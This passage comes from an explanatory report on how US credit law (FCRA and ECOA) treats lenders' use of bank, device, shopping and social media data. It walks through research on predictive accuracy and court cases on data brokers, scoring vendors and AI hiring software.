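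- the rules on what a lender may ask, including the ban on asking about race and sex
- the list of protected characteristics, except in special credit programs
- the protections for married applicants
- the duty to send adverse action notices
- the duty to keep records
- the right to a copy of a home appraisal

The four conditions for scoring systems also survived. The CFPB revised its official comments on them but did not amend the definition itself.

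### The two acts compared

Applicants' right to sue is somewhat clearer under ECOA than under the FCRA. Most courts read a 2003 amendment to the FCRA as barring consumers from suing over the notice a lender must send when it refuses someone because of a consumer report. Fischl would probably lose that half of his case today. Consumers also can't sue a furnisher under the FCRA simply for reporting something false, although they can sue if it fails to investigate a dispute a bureau passes on.

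An applicant can sue a creditor for violating any of ECOA's requirements, and she now has five years to sue. The 1976 amendments also preserved her ability to seek the lender's "credit granting standards" through the usual court procedures for obtaining evidence. For Denise, those standards would include the model, but she would have to file a lawsuit over a $5,000 loan to obtain it.

| | FCRA | ECOA |
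|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Consumer reporting agencies, furnishers, and lenders and others who use consumer reports | Creditors |
| What triggers a duty | Compiling, supplying, selling or using information for a consumer report | A credit application or any other part of a credit transaction, whatever data the creditor uses |
| What the consumer gets | Limits on who sees her report, access to her file, correction of errors, and the agency's name after a refusal | A decision within 30 days, specific reasons for a refusal, and protection from discrimination |
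| Who can sue | Consumers (with the exceptions above), federal agencies and state officials | Applicants, federal agencies and the U.S. Attorney General |

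## What non-traditional data do lenders use, and does it predict repayment?

The FCRA and ECOA leave lenders mostly free to choose their inputs, so their choices depend largely on what data they can get and whether it predicts repayment. Denise's lender probably uses more kinds of data than most real lenders do. Most rely on credit bureau files, and a growing number ask for bank data. Few US lenders appear to score people on their social media.

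US regulators publish no regular count of how many lenders use each kind of data. The available evidence comes from company announcements, vendors' surveys and a few official reports. For several kinds of data, there are only examples and no percentages.

### What US lenders use now

Bank-account data has the clearest record of adoption. In September 2025, Chase announced that it would use Nova Credit, which turns bank transactions into information for lenders, to help assess applicants' cash flow. PayPal announced a deal with Nova Credit a day later, according to PYMNTS's *Cash Flow Data Lets Banks See Borrowers That FICO Scores Miss*. In December, the CFPB's *The Consumer Credit Card Market* (2025) told Congress that this kind of data was helping people get credit cards, particularly those with short credit histories. PYMNTS's *Lenders Find Creditworthy Borrowers Hiding in the Data* (2026)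 describes lenders using it to supplement conventional scores. But FinRegLab found adoption mainly at large banks and financial technology companies, which can best afford to change their systems.

In Mastercard's *Expanding access to credit through smarter insights*, 76% of lenders said their use of alternative data had grown over five years. Mastercard sells this kind of data, and the figure doesn't measure how much of it lenders use, since a lender that went from almost none to a little would also report growth. Mastercard's *State of Credit Decisioning* reports that 89% of lenders still use at least one form of traditional data for consumer loans, so lenders seem to be mostly adding the new data to credit bureau files, not replacing them.

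Lenders can get rent and utility payment records from a credit bureau, if the landlord or utility reports them, or look for the payments in the applicant's bank account. FinRegLab's analysts searched bank account data for similar payments of more than $50 at regular intervals, with at least three in some three-month period. That search would find Denise's rent if she pays her landlord by bank transfer, but not if she gives cash to a roommate. In *BNPL, Rent and Trended Data are Reshaping How Borrowers are Judged*, an opinion article in the trade publication HousingWire, Raynaud (2026) argues that rent reporting is changing how mortgage lenders assess people, but doesn't establish how many lenders have changed.

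Raynaud makes the same argument about buy-now-pay-later (BNPL) loans, which typically split a purchase into four payments. The CFPB collected data from six large providers on loans they made in 2022 and 2023. American Banker's *BNPL growing as charge-offs and late fees decline* reports that losses and late fees both fell. These declines are a good sign for BNPL loans, but they don't show whether someone who repays a BNPL loan on time will also repay a car loan, or how many other lenders check BNPL payment history.

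In 2019, the CFPB described Upstart's model as including applicants' education and employment history. Upstart is the most prominent example, and it is unclear how many other lenders use similar data.

The same goes for device and browsing signals. Lenders also collect these to catch fraud. A lender that records the make of Denise's phone may only be checking that a thief in another country isn't applying in her name, so collection alone does not show that the lender uses the data to predict default.

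The US card company CompuCredit's use of shopping behavior is well documented, but it dates from the 2000s. Today a lender is more likely to get this information as part of bank data. An applicant who shares a year of transactions to prove her income also shows the lender where she shops. The aggregator that supplied FinRegLab's data sorts transactions into 64 categories, and FinRegLab's analysts used the number of large purchases as a sign of affluence.

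The Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025) lists social media posts among possible inputs, along with phone type and location, but gives no example of a US lender using them. It explains that a lender might prefer bank data because many bank-account measures resemble parts of an ordinary credit score. Overdrafts, for example, correspond to missed payments, and the age of the account to the length of a credit history. A model using non-financial data may find a mathematical relationship to repayment with "no obvious nexus to creditworthiness". A lender would therefore find it easier to explain to Denise, or to a bank examiner, why overdrafts matter than to explain her social media score.

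### How much bank data adds

Researchers usually judge a credit model by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

FinRegLab's 2025 comparison of logistic regression with machine learning is also the most useful US test of bank data, because it varied the data and the technique separately. It used 424,546 observations of people who opened a credit account in the twelve months to March 2019. Each had a credit bureau file and at least six months of history from a main checking account. About 2.3% of them defaulted within a year, defined as falling 90 days behind or a worse outcome, such as bankruptcy. The analysts built their models on three-quarters of the observations and tested them on the rest.

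| Model | AUC | Approved if the cut-off is a 3% risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, bureau data | 0.865 | 65.2% |
| Logistic regression, bureau and bank data | 0.868 | 65.7% |
| Machine learning, bureau data | 0.883 | 67.7% |
| Machine learning, bureau and bank data | 0.885 | 68.2% |

Most of the improvement came from machine learning. Once a machine-learning model had the bureau file, adding bank data raised its AUC by about 0.002. This means that, given a thousand pairs of one borrower who repaid and one who defaulted, it ranked about two more pairs correctly. It also approved another half a percent of applicants. The effect is small for any one lender, but it could matter to a lot of people, because Americans opened about 55 million credit card accounts at similar levels of risk in 2023.

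Bank data alone predicted repayment noticeably less well. The machine-learning model without a bureau file had an AUC of about 0.76 for people on low and moderate incomes and 0.79 for everyone else, far better than the 0.5 that guessing would give. It was about twice as likely as the models that included bureau data to approve people who later defaulted. Bank data alone might be good enough for someone who has no bureau file, but these results don't justify ignoring a file that exists.

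FinRegLab's study probably understates how much bank data helps predict repayment by people with short credit histories. It left out anyone without a credit score, and its sample leaned towards people with good scores and higher incomes. FinRegLab expects that bank data would have helped more in a representative sample, but says it can't be sure. In other ways, the results may look better than they would in practice. The test accounts came from the same twelve months as the accounts used to build the models, so the study could not show how well the models work in a recession. It also left out people whose every application was refused that year, because they had no new loan to repay. JPMorgan Chase and Capital One, which both lend to consumers, supported the work.

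Studies of business loans also found that bank data improves predictions of repayment. In FinRegLab's *Sharpening the Focus* (2025), bank data raised the AUC of a model for small-business loans from 0.652 to 0.663. The gain was particularly large for young businesses and owners with low credit scores. *Cash Flow Underwriting with Bank Transaction Data* (2025) used data on 611 applicants to a Malaysian lender and found that bank statements improved every model tested. It adds only a little evidence because the sample is tiny and the Malaysian market is very different from the US market.

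### Two older results that people still cite

The best-known study of device data, *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2020), analyzed more than 250,000 purchases at a German online retailer that let customers pay after delivery. It used simple signals that the website could record for free, such as the customer's device, email provider, time of purchase and typing errors. These signals alone predicted repayment with an AUC of 0.696, against 0.683 for a credit bureau score. Combining the two gave 0.736, so the signals contained information that the bureau did not have. They also predicted repayment about equally well for customers who had no bureau score.

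This is an impressive result for data that costs almost nothing, but the German retailer's bureau score was a fairly weak benchmark. A conventional US credit score had an AUC of about 0.87 in FinRegLab's sample. The samples are too different for a strict comparison, but matching a credit score clearly meant less at the German retailer. Berg and colleagues also softened their claim. They wrote in the 2018 working paper that the signals "equal or exceed" the information in bureau scores, and in the published version that they "match" it.

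The other problem is the kind of debt studied. Wang (2019), in *Discussion of "On the Rise of FinTechs"*, called the evidence convincing but questioned how the sample was selected and whether the findings would apply to longer loans. Carelessness may largely explain who forgets to pay a furniture bill, but someone with a three-year car loan is more likely to fall behind because she lost her job, and it's not obvious that her email provider predicts that.

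The second result comes from Upstart, which received a no-action letter from the CFPB in 2017. The letter stated that the agency's staff did not intend to take enforcement action over a particular practice. In return, Upstart agreed to compare its model with a hypothetical one that used only traditional data and no machine learning. The CFPB published highlights of the comparison in 2019 in *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter*. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than the hypothetical one, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. The 16% is a relative reduction, so a 20% rate would fall to about 17%.

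The model approved applicants with credit scores from 620 to 660 about twice as often as the traditional model did. It was also 32% more likely to approve applicants under 25 and 13% more likely to approve those with incomes under $50,000.

These numbers warrant some caution because Upstart ran the simulations itself and the CFPB did not replicate them. Upstart also built the comparison model, and a weak one would have made its own model look better. The published highlights contain no default rates, so they don't show whether the extra borrowers repaid. They also combine the effects of new data and machine learning. In FinRegLab's later study, where the two can be separated, machine learning accounted for most of the gain. That study used bank data instead of education data, so it doesn't settle the question for Upstart, but the 27% figure is still not good evidence that a person's degree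 predicts repayment.

### Models that read the raw data

FinRegLab's analysts turned raw bank transactions into 1,976 measures, such as the number of days since the last overdraft. Some newer models skip most of this work by using transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which can learn patterns directly from a long sequence of transactions.

*Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) describes a model of this kind at Nubank, a digital bank that operates mainly in Latin America. The model improved the AUC for predicting credit default by 1.25% over LightGBM, which combines decision trees much as XGBoost does. This was three times the gain from a typical new model that made a significant difference to the business. The bank has since deployed such models to more than 100 million users.

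PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026) reports that Affirm, a large BNPL lender, has started using a transformer-based model of this kind at US checkouts. The model approves some people Affirm's older models would have turned down, including people with no FICO score, the most widely used type of credit score. These borrowers' repayment records will be a better test of the model than the number of approvals.

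Language models themselves are at an earlier stage in lending. *LendNova* (2026) presents one that assesses credit risk directly from bureau data, without first converting the file into a table of measures. This changes how the lender reads the file but adds no new information about the borrower. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (2025), a review of the field, includes systems that go further, with some estimating risk from news headlines and one combining financial data with personality traits extracted by a language model. These are research projects and don't show that any US lender decides consumer loans this way. But they make it much easier to turn someone's writing into a number, and the difficulty of doing that used to be one of the practical obstacles to social media scoring.

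Models trained on raw transactions also make it harder to separate cash flow from shopping habits. A lender that designs its measures by hand can count overdrafts and exclude payments to bars, but a model trained on the full list of payments may learn to use the bar payments unless someone removes them first.

### The people without a credit score

The strongest argument for non-traditional data is that some people have very little traditional data. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB’s credit invisibles estimate*, estimate that 13.5 million American adults had no credit record in December 2010. The standard figure for years was 26 million, from a 2015 CFPB report. That figure was too high because the original data left out people whose records contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts.

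Most of these people still had no score, so the correction mainly moved them from one group of unscored people to another. Kambara and Luce estimate that by December 2020, 7.0 million adults (2.7%) had no credit record and about 25 million more (9.8%) had a record too old or too thin to score. In total, roughly 32 million people had no score, down from a corrected figure of 43 million in 2010.

Estimates of how many people without credit scores could benefit from bank data need the same correction. FinRegLab suggests that lenders could use this data to score 18 to 40 million people with little credit history, but that calculation starts from 50 million adults without scores, a figure based on the old CFPB percentages. Starting from 32 million gives a lower range. About 6.4% of adults had no bank account in 2023. If none of them has a credit score either, lenders could use bank data to score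 about 16 million of the 32 million. If instead about 80% of people without scores have a usable account, the number is closer to 26 million. A score would not guarantee approval, and some of these people would turn out to be bad risks.

Denise probably isn't one of the 32 million, since a single active credit card is usually enough for a score. She belongs to a larger group, consumers with no more than two credit accounts on file, which Equifax estimated at 62 million in 2022. Lenders find these people harder to judge and may charge them more or ask for extra evidence.

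Automated analysis of bank data could also make very small loans worth offering. The Federal Reserve calculates that a $500 loan repaid in three installments at a 36% annual rate earns the lender about $30. Paying an employee to read the applicant's bank statements could use up most of that, even before any losses from missed payments. Software can do the same check almost instantly. For many borrowers, the alternative is a payday loan, which can cost nearly 400% a year.

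### What can go wrong

Bank data is messier than a credit bureau file. Banks describe the same type of payment in different ways, so software has to infer what each one was for. To avoid counting transfers between a person's own accounts as income or spending, FinRegLab's analysts removed payments of identical amounts made within three days of each other. This only works if the person has linked both accounts. If Denise moves $300 a month into a savings account that she didn't link, the lender may conclude that she spends everything she earns.

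A model can also predict repayment well for a few years and then stop working. The Federal Reserve warns that many models using alternative data have not been through a full business cycle. The risk seems greater for device signals than for bank balances. Running out of money will always make it harder to repay a loan, but what a particular phone or email provider indicates about a borrower depends on who uses it at the time.

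Applicants can also game signals that are easy to change. Denise could open a new email account in five minutes and apply at noon instead of one in the morning, without becoming any more likely to repay. Faking a year of regular wages would be much harder. Once applicants learn which signals count, the easily changed ones lose their predictive value, so a lender that uses them has a reason to keep them secret.

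Secrecy causes its own harm, because people who don't know what a lender is watching may avoid anything that could look bad. Customers of CompuCredit, an Atlanta company that marketed Visa cards to people with poor credit, had good reason to do so. The company opened more than four million accounts for one of these cards, the Aspire Core. Its mailings offered credit lines of up to $3,250, and the material that came with the card encouraged people to "use it whenever and wherever you want".

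The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2008) alleged that CompuCredit used a "behavioral" scoring model that lowered customers' credit limits for certain uses of the card. These included cash advances, which the mailings had promoted as a benefit, and payments to marriage counselors, personal counselors, tire repair shops, bars, pool halls, pawnshops and massage parlors. The complaint also alleged that the company sometimes cut a customer's limit below what she already owed and then charged her a fee for being over it.

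These purchases may well have predicted default. Marriage counseling may be a sign of a coming divorce, and divorce is expensive. But a couple who knew about the model would have had a reason to pay the counselor in cash or avoid counseling altogether.

The FTC brought this part of the case under the general federal ban on deceptive business practices, not the FCRA or ECOA. It objected that CompuCredit had not told people how their purchases could affect their credit. From early 2005, at least one mailing mentioned behavior scoring in the middle of a page of dense small print, which the agency considered inadequate. CompuCredit settled in December 2008 and agreed to provide at least $114 million in redress, according to the FTC (2008). That sum also covered other charges, including hidden fees. The FTC never argued in its complaint that it was illegal for a lender to hold marriage counseling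 against a customer, so CompuCredit might have avoided this charge by printing its list of merchants where people would see it.

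## When does a supplier of social media or browsing data fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act?

CompuCredit based its behavioral scores on purchases customers made with its own cards, not on a report it had bought, so the FCRA gave customers no right to see or dispute the scores. Denise's lender, by contrast, bought her social media score from a company that had looked her up. If that company is a consumer reporting agency, she can find out who it is, see the data it holds on her and dispute mistakes, but otherwise she has very little protection.

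### Two definitions that depend on each other

A consumer report, in the wording that the FTC (2012) reprints, is a "written, oral, or other communication of any information by a consumer reporting agency". The information must bear on at least one of the following: the consumer's creditworthiness, credit standing, capacity to take on debt, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or way of living. It must also be "used or expected to be used or collected", at least partly, to help decide whether the consumer is eligible for personal credit or insurance, a job, or something else on the act's list of permitted purposes.

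Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a consumer reporting agency is anyone who, for money or on a cooperative nonprofit basis, regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties".

Each definition contains the other. Information is a consumer report only if an agency supplies it, and a company is an agency only if its purpose is to supply consumer reports. A company that wants to stay outside the act can therefore attack either definition. In practice, Denise would have to establish four things about the company that scored her:

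- It regularly assembles or evaluates information about people and charges for it.
- The information bears on one of the seven subjects.
- Somebody uses the information to decide on eligibility for credit, or the company expects that use or collected the information for it.
- The company's purpose is to supply such reports to others.

The list of subjects is so broad that social media data will nearly always qualify. Congress had more intrusive information in mind. According to Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, from a current lawsuit over hiring software, Senator Proxmire described a company with dossiers on 45 million people when he introduced the bill. The dossiers covered their drinking, marital problems and adultery. Denise's posts and contacts are evidence of the same sort of thing, although she supplied them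 herself.

Not all personal data counts as consumer report information. In a 2000 case against TransUnion, the FTC decided that a person's age does, because it bears on her capacity for credit and lenders use it. The FTC did not think the evidence showed the same for her name, telephone number or mother's maiden name. Most courts have also treated bare contact details as outside the definition. Denise's email address might therefore not count on its own, but a score calculated from the accounts connected to it would.

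In its 2016 report *Big Data*, the FTC warned that data brokers that compile social media information may be consumer reporting agencies if their customers will use it to decide who is eligible for credit, jobs, insurance or housing, according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird. The FTC's main example was Spokeo, a website that built profiles of people from online and offline sources, including social networks. The profiles could include someone's hobbies, ethnicity, religion and photographs.

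Spokeo had marketed these profiles to recruiters and human resources departments. The FTC alleged that this made Spokeo a consumer reporting agency and that it had ignored its duties as one, including using reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy. Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle the case in 2012.

The Spokeo settlement is good evidence of how the FTC reads the act, but weaker evidence of what a court would decide, because no judge had to rule on the FTC's theory. Spokeo's customers were hiring people rather than lending to them, but that difference matters less because the act's definition of a consumer report treats credit and employment alike. A company that sells social media scores to lenders and tells them the scores predict default is at least as clear a case for coverage as Spokeo was.

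### Sellers that disclaim credit use

A company that sells consumer reports can't sell the same information to advertisers, so data brokers with large marketing businesses have a strong reason to avoid falling under the act. They can try to avoid it through contracts that forbid customers to use the data for credit, insurance or employment.

In 2010, Spokeo changed its terms of service to say that it was not a consumer reporting agency. The FTC considered this inadequate because the company had done little to stop existing customers from using its profiles for hiring. The National Law Review concludes from the 2016 report that a website disclaimer is not enough to avoid the Act. It also cites the FTC's 2014 case against Instant Checkmate, which sold background reports. The FTC alleged that the company's advertising, including its Google ads, had promoted the reports for screening employees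 and tenants.

Some courts have looked past disclaimers too. In *Harrington v. ChoicePoint* (2005), a federal court in California held that a data broker should have expected customers to use its information for purposes the FCRA covers, even though its contracts prohibited this. FTC staff were more lenient in 2011, saying that a report should fall outside the act if the seller had taken reasonable steps to prevent such use, didn't know about it and couldn't reasonably have anticipated it. The CFPB's *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2024), a proposed rule that the agency later dropped, lists facts that regulators have considered relevant. They include whether the seller screens its customers, whether it advertises the data only for other uses, and whether it audits how customers use the data.

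*Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019) is the most important decision in the sellers' favor. Thomson Reuters ran CLEAR, a search service that investigators and government agencies used to look people up. Georgia's public health department used it to check Lindsey Kidd, who had applied for a job there, and the results wrongly showed a theft conviction. She didn't get the job. The federal appeals court in New York held that Thomson Reuters was not a consumer reporting agency because it had not specifically intended to supply consumer reports. It had prohibited customers from using CLEAR for FCRA purposes, made them confirm that they wouldn't, and monitored how they used it.

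In *Harrington*, the California court considered what the seller should have expected, which comes from the definition of a consumer report, while the New York court in *Kidd* considered the seller's purpose, which comes from the definition of an agency. Both definitions must be met, so a seller with a genuine purpose other than credit can win under *Kidd* even if it might have foreseen that some customers would break the rules. *Kidd* binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, though others may follow it.

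Kidd lost a job over a false record and had no claim against Thomson Reuters, which supplied it. But the company had taken precautions that many data brokers don't. The CFPB described research funded by the U.S. Military Academy in which researchers bought named service members' income, net worth and credit rating with "virtually no vetting". A broker that sells to anyone who pays will find it harder to persuade a judge that its disclaimer reflects its real purpose.

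A disclaimer would not exempt the company that scored Denise from the Act, because it sold the score to a lender for a loan decision. A harder case is a company that sells social media data for fraud checks to a second company, which turns the data into a credit score. The Act would cover the second company but, under *Kidd*, probably not the first. Denise could therefore dispute the score but might have trouble getting the first company to correct a mistake in its data.

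### Information from a company's own dealings

Denise's lender recorded her typing errors and the make of her phone through its own website, then used this data in its own lending decision. No agency supplied a report to a third party, so the FCRA does not apply, however detailed the lender's records are.

Congress also excluded reports that contain "information solely as to transactions or experiences" between the consumer and the company making the report. This lets Denise's landlord tell a lender that she pays on time without becoming a credit bureau. Because of the word "solely," the exclusion would no longer apply if the landlord added information from her previous landlords and regularly sold the result.

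*Sweet v. LinkedIn* (2015) applied the exclusion to a social network. LinkedIn let paying subscribers search for people who had worked at the same company as a job applicant at the same time. Employers could use the results to find references the applicant hadn't chosen. Tracee Sweet lost a job opportunity after an employer checked her references. She and other users argued that the search results were consumer reports.

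A federal judge in California dismissed their claims for several reasons. The employment histories came from LinkedIn's own dealings with its members, who had entered them. LinkedIn had gathered the information to help members share it, not to supply consumer reports. The results were mostly about the possible references and did not describe the applicant's character or reputation. Finally, the judge thought LinkedIn had marketed the feature as a way to find references, and that employers would not use the list itself to judge who was eligible for the job.

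Oddly, the decision could give the company with the most information about Denise the best argument for escaping the act. A company that copies her profile from a social network and sells a score based on it can't use the exclusion, because it has no dealings with her. The social network does have dealings with her, so if it calculated a score from her activity on its own site and sold it to lenders, it could argue that the score contained only its own experience of her.

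*Sweet* doesn't settle that question. LinkedIn's search produced a list of names, whereas lenders would buy a credit score about the applicant to decide on her application. To stay outside the Act, the network would also have to leave out information from other companies. It probably couldn't use her friends' repayment records either, since those come from the friends' dealings with their own lenders.

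Companies in the same corporate group get wider exclusions. If Denise's lender belonged to a group that also ran a shopping website, the website could give the lender a record of what she had bought there. It could also pass on social media data it had obtained elsewhere, if the group had first clearly told her about this kind of sharing and given her the chance to refuse. In 2003, Congress removed these exclusions for medical information, including lists based on what someone has paid for medical products.

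### Data about a household or an area

The act defines a consumer as an individual, so a seller might try to avoid it by describing an applicant's neighborhood without naming the applicant. The CFPB found data brokers selling lists with titles such as "Credit Crunched: City Families", and a lender could learn a good deal about an applicant from such a label.

In 2011, FTC staff took the view that information that doesn't identify a specific consumer is not a consumer report, even if a lender uses it to help decide on an application. But they considered a list of people who all have active credit accounts to be a series of consumer reports, because being on the list reveals something about each person.

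The FTC's 2016 report abandoned the staff's general view, a change that WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Long-Awaited “Big Data” Report* also notes. In the report's example, a lender asks an applicant for her ZIP code and information about her social media use and shopping. It removes her name and sends the rest to an analytics firm. The firm returns a score based on the creditworthiness of people with the same characteristics, knowing the lender will use it to decide on a loan. The FTC would probably treat that score as a consumer report.

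This reading makes sense because the firm produced the score for a decision about one applicant. If removing her name were enough, any scoring company could avoid the FCRA by asking lenders to send a reference number instead. But if a broker publishes the average income of every ZIP code and Denise's lender looks hers up, those averages are probably outside the act, because the broker didn't prepare them for a decision about her. They may still affect her application just as much. The FTC's report is also only guidance, and a court could prefer the staff's older view.

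### Vendors that supply only software

Many lenders use models that another company built. In *Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae* (2019), a federal appeals court considered whether building such a model makes a company a consumer reporting agency. Fannie Mae buys mortgages from lenders, who use its Desktop Underwriter software to check whether it would buy a particular loan. The lender enters the application, obtains the borrower's credit reports, and receives a recommendation.

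Richard and Kristin Zabriskie had trouble refinancing their home because the software treated an earlier short sale as a foreclosure. (In a short sale, the lender lets the owner sell the home for less than they owe on it.) They argued that Fannie Mae had evaluated their credit information and so had to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy.

A divided court disagreed, holding that the lenders did the assembling and evaluating, using a tool Fannie Mae supplied. Even if Fannie Mae did evaluate the information, its purpose was to buy mortgages, not to supply consumer reports.

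The decision leaves a gap in protection that borrowers can't close by disputing their files with a credit bureau. The bureau has to correct its own data, but the Zabriskies' problem was how the software interpreted that data. Denise would be in much the same position if her lender used a vendor's model that misread an accurate entry in her file.

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI* may show what happens when a software vendor also supplies data. Eightfold, whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal, makes software that scores job applicants from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the company in January 2026, alleging that it produces consumer reports without giving applicants a chance to review or dispute them. According to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), they also claim that it labels people as a "team player" or an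 "introvert". Although the case is about jobs, the same definition of a consumer reporting agency would apply to a company that scores borrowers.

The plaintiffs' best argument is that Eightfold does more than process what an employer gives it. In their complaint, they quote the company's marketing, which mentions the profiles of more than a billion people and public sources such as LinkedIn and job boards. They also allege that Eightfold collects social media profiles, location data and records of internet activity.

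The complaint relies on the CFPB's 2024 guidance. The CFPB thought a developer could be assembling or evaluating information if it collected data on workers to train the algorithm, or used data from sources other than the employer receiving the score. TechSpot's *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce* reports that the agency has since rescinded this guidance. The plaintiffs can still make the same argument from the statute, but without the regulator's support.

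Eightfold denies the social media allegation, saying that it does "not scrape social media and the like" (quoted in Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*). In April, it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the FCRA doesn't apply to software that analyzes information applicants provide for an employer's internal use (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)).

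*The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (Polenberg, 2026) defends this position. Polenberg, a trial lawyer who represents businesses, thinks the court should consider who gathered the information, who delivered a report to whom, and who controlled the system. He also argues that AI software produces a result only when a customer activates it, so its developer is not supplying a report.

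That last argument would also exempt credit bureaus, which usually produce a report only when a lender orders one, and nobody doubts that bureaus are covered. Polenberg's question about who gathered the information is much more useful. An employer that runs the software on résumés it received is doing its own evaluation with someone else's tool, as the lenders were in *Zabriskie*. If Eightfold adds facts about the applicant from elsewhere, it looks more like a background-check company. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) also predicts that the source of the inputs will matter, and notes that a score can be a consumer report even when an algorithm produced it.

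It is harder to say whether the Act covers information about other people that Eightfold used only to train its model, because that information may have shaped the applicant's score but is not about her.

The case is now in federal court in California, where *Zabriskie* is binding. That helps Eightfold, but at this stage the judge must generally assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, including those about social media. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the case as undecided on October 1.

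The company that scored Denise found her profiles itself. It would struggle to present itself as a software vendor even if Eightfold wins.

### Where data aggregators stand

The aggregator that copied Denise's bank transactions is harder to classify. Her permission doesn't take the data outside the FCRA. The act lists a consumer's written instructions as a permitted reason for supplying a report, so Congress expected consumers to authorize some reports themselves.

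The exclusion for a company's own dealings doesn't apply to the aggregator either, because the transactions were between Denise and her bank. The exclusion would apply if the bank sent its records straight to the lender. The same list of payments could therefore be a consumer report when it comes through an aggregator but not when it comes directly from the bank.

An aggregator's best argument is that it doesn't assemble or evaluate anything. FTC staff accepted in 2011 that a company that only transmits information mechanically is not a consumer reporting agency. An aggregator that copies Denise's transactions and passes them on unchanged could claim that it only transmits information.

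But most lenders want more than a raw list. FinRegLab's aggregator sorted the transactions into categories, which involves judging what each payment was for. A company that also estimates Denise's income or combines her accounts at several banks evaluates even more. Some companies in this market accept that the Act covers them. Nova Credit and Plaid Check, a subsidiary of the large aggregator Plaid, both operate as consumer reporting agencies.

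So Denise probably has full FCRA rights over the bank data if the aggregator organized or analyzed them for the lender. If the aggregator only passed the data on, it is unclear whether she has those rights.

### The data broker proposal

In December 2024, the CFPB tried to settle several of these questions by proposing to interpret the two definitions in Regulation V, its main set of FCRA rules, for the first time. It was mainly concerned about brokers that sold sensitive data to advertisers, scammers and stalkers, but its definitions would also have applied to sales to lenders.

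In its proposal, the CFPB started from the phrase "used or expected to be used or collected" and reasoned that "used" must add something to the other two terms. Under this reading, information that a lender actually used to decide on an application would be a consumer report, whatever the seller had expected and however many companies the information had passed through.

The CFPB's example was a company that sells data on people's travel preferences for marketing. If a buyer used the data to decide who could get credit, and the seller met the other parts of the definition, the seller would become a consumer reporting agency. It would not have to know that it was supplying consumer reports, whereas *Kidd* required a company to intend to supply them.

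Sellers would also have been responsible for uses they should have expected. Information about a person's credit history, credit score, debt payments, or income or financial tier would have counted as a consumer report almost regardless of the buyer's purpose. The CFPB argued that lenders typically use this information, so anyone selling it should expect that use.

The CFPB also wanted to define "assembling or evaluating" broadly, so that collecting, retaining or verifying information, or altering its content, would have been enough. This would have made it very difficult for a data aggregator to claim that it was only passing data on, and would have strengthened the case against software vendors that keep data about the people they score.

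None of the four types includes social media or browsing data, so a company selling either would have been covered only because of how buyers used the data or how the company should have expected them to use it. The rule would have made little difference to Denise's score, since the company sold it directly to a lender for a loan decision. The rule would have helped more if the data had passed through several companies or if the original seller had relied on a disclaimer.

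The CFPB's proposal would have stopped credit bureaus from selling "credit header" data, such as names, addresses and Social Security numbers, to buyers who have no permitted purpose for obtaining a credit report. Data companies raised several objections, including Equifax's argument that such details don't meet the definition of a consumer report. The CFPB replied that Congress had specifically allowed the bureaus to give identifying details to government bodies, which would have been unnecessary if the act didn't restrict those details. That is a reasonable argument, but most court decisions supported Equifax.

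Others doubted that the proposal was consistent with the plain text of the FCRA, or that the CFPB had the authority to issue much of it. The CFPB acknowledged that courts had tended to consider the particular communication and the particular buyer, though it was unclear how many had heard arguments for the alternative. The rule on actual use was probably the most vulnerable to legal challenge, because it would have imposed the duties of a credit bureau on a careful seller if one customer broke its contract. After *Loper Bright*, a court would not have had to defer to the CFPB on whether Congress intended this. The agency's best answer was that Congress had authorized it to prevent evasion of the act, and that an intent requirement rewards companies for not asking what their customers do with the data.

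The CFPB, under new leadership, withdrew the proposal on May 15, 2025, so no court had to decide the question. The agency gave two main reasons in its notice, *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025). It was revising its interpretation of the FCRA, and the proposal no longer matched that interpretation or the agency's policy goals. It also thought objections about the statute's text and the agency's authority needed careful consideration.

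The withdrawal did not change the statute, so its coverage of companies that sell social media scores to lenders is the same as before. But people like Denise still have to rely on a few court decisions, most of them about jobs, that reach different conclusions.

### The right to ask about other sources

If the data company is not a consumer reporting agency, Denise still has one right under section 1681m(b). This right has been in the act since 1970 but gets little attention. It applies when a lender refuses someone personal credit, or charges more for it, at least partly because of information from an outside source other than a consumer reporting agency. The information must bear on one of the same seven subjects as a consumer report.

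The lender must tell Denise about this right when it tells her about the refusal. She then has 60 days to ask in writing for the reasons, and the lender must disclose the "nature of the information" within a reasonable time. A similar rule covers some information from the lender's affiliates and gives the lender 30 days to answer. That rule doesn't cover the affiliate's own dealings with her, so if a sister company reported what she had bought on its website, she would have no right to ask about it.

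Denise might wait several weeks and then learn that the lender used "information about your online presence". The section doesn't require the lender to name the company, show her the data or tell her the score. Nobody has to investigate if she says the information is about a different Denise Walker. If the lender ignores her request, she probably can't sue, as with the act's other refusal notice.

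To choose between the two notices, the lender has to decide for itself whether the company that sold it the score is a consumer reporting agency. It has to name the company only if it is one. If the lender wrongly decides that it isn't, Denise won't learn the company's name, which she needs to argue that the lender was wrong.

### What this means for Denise's four sources

ECOA covers all four sources, but Denise's rights under the FCRA differ from one to the next.

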